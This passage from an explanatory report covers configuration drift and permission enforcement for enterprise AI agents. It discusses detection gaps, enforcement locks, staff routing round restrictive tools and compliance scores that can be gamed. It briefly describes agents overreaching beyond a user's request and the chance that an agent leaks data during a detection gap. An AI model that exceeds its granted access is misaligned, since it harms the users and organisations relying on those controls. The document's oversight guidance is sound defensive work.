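| Daily | Ten days | 10.5 days | 35 |
| Daily | One hour | 13 hours | 2 |

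The rate of 0.5 is invented, since nobody has published a real one. The calculation also assumes that changes arrive evenly over time, that every check finds every deviation, that nobody reverses one earlier, and that fixes last. The number of open deviations would also vary widely around the average. On the monthly schedule, it would climb to 133 just before each batch of fixes took effect, then drop to 33.

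The assumption that checks find everything is the least realistic. Suppose the company compares only settings files, 10 of the 100 monthly deviations leave those files unchanged, and each of those 10 goes unnoticed for a year. In the long run, an average of 10 × 12 = 120 hidden deviations would be open at any time, compared with about 2 visible ones. This company would gain far more from checking live tool lists and model versions than from checking its files every hour.

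Thirteen hours is also plenty of time for an agent to leak data, so it is better to lock the settings that could do the most harm than to reset them after they change.

### When enforcement backfires

Automatic enforcement can interrupt legitimate work. One of Claude Code's locks makes it ignore all permission rules except the administrator's, including the rules Cowork supplies for folders a user has connected. In sessions set to ask before edits, Cowork then can't show the prompt and reports each write as blocked. Anthropic's fix is to add the folders to the central policy. Testing the lock on a few machines first is safer than applying it to every laptop at once.

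Handling changes according to their risk also helps. *Demo* describes tfdrift, a tool that sorts cloud drift into four levels of severity. In a test on Amazon cloud workloads, it cut alerts by 73% while keeping 94% security coverage. For agents, the loop could immediately reverse any change that widens access or turns off a log, and leave other changes until the end of the session. In an emergency, an administrator should be able to grant a 24-hour exception so that the loop doesn't undo a repair that is still needed.

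A more serious worry is that strict settings push staff towards tools nobody has approved. Central settings in Claude Code apply only to that program, and an employee who dislikes them can call a model from another one. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because fatigue from permission prompts was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. This is a vendor's customer story, and there appear to be no figures on how many people leave an approved agent because of its restrictions.

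Letting staff write the rules doesn't solve the problem. In the study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote standing rules for an agent, and mostly chose to have it ask for permission. When it asked, they approved many actions that went beyond their original request. A better response is to answer requests for exceptions within a day or two and to check network, sign-in and expense records for unapproved tools. If several teams request the same exception, the rule is probably wrong and the company should change the baseline.

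A compliance score can also improve while the risk stays the same. With 50 settings on each of 200 agents, there are 10,000 values to check. The slow schedule, with 83 open deviations, scores 99.2%, and the fast one scores 99.98%. An account that can read every customer record lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points, the same as a log deleted a day early. The score also rises if administrators add rules that every agent already meets, or record a deviation as an exception. Marsh McLennan found that firms which enforce and redeploy their settings make fewer claims. That is a reason to run the loop, but it doesn't show that a higher score means fewer breaches.

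Managers can judge drift better from a short list of open deviations that widen an agent's access, the age of the oldest one, exceptions past their expiry date, and forbidden actions that succeeded in the latest tests.
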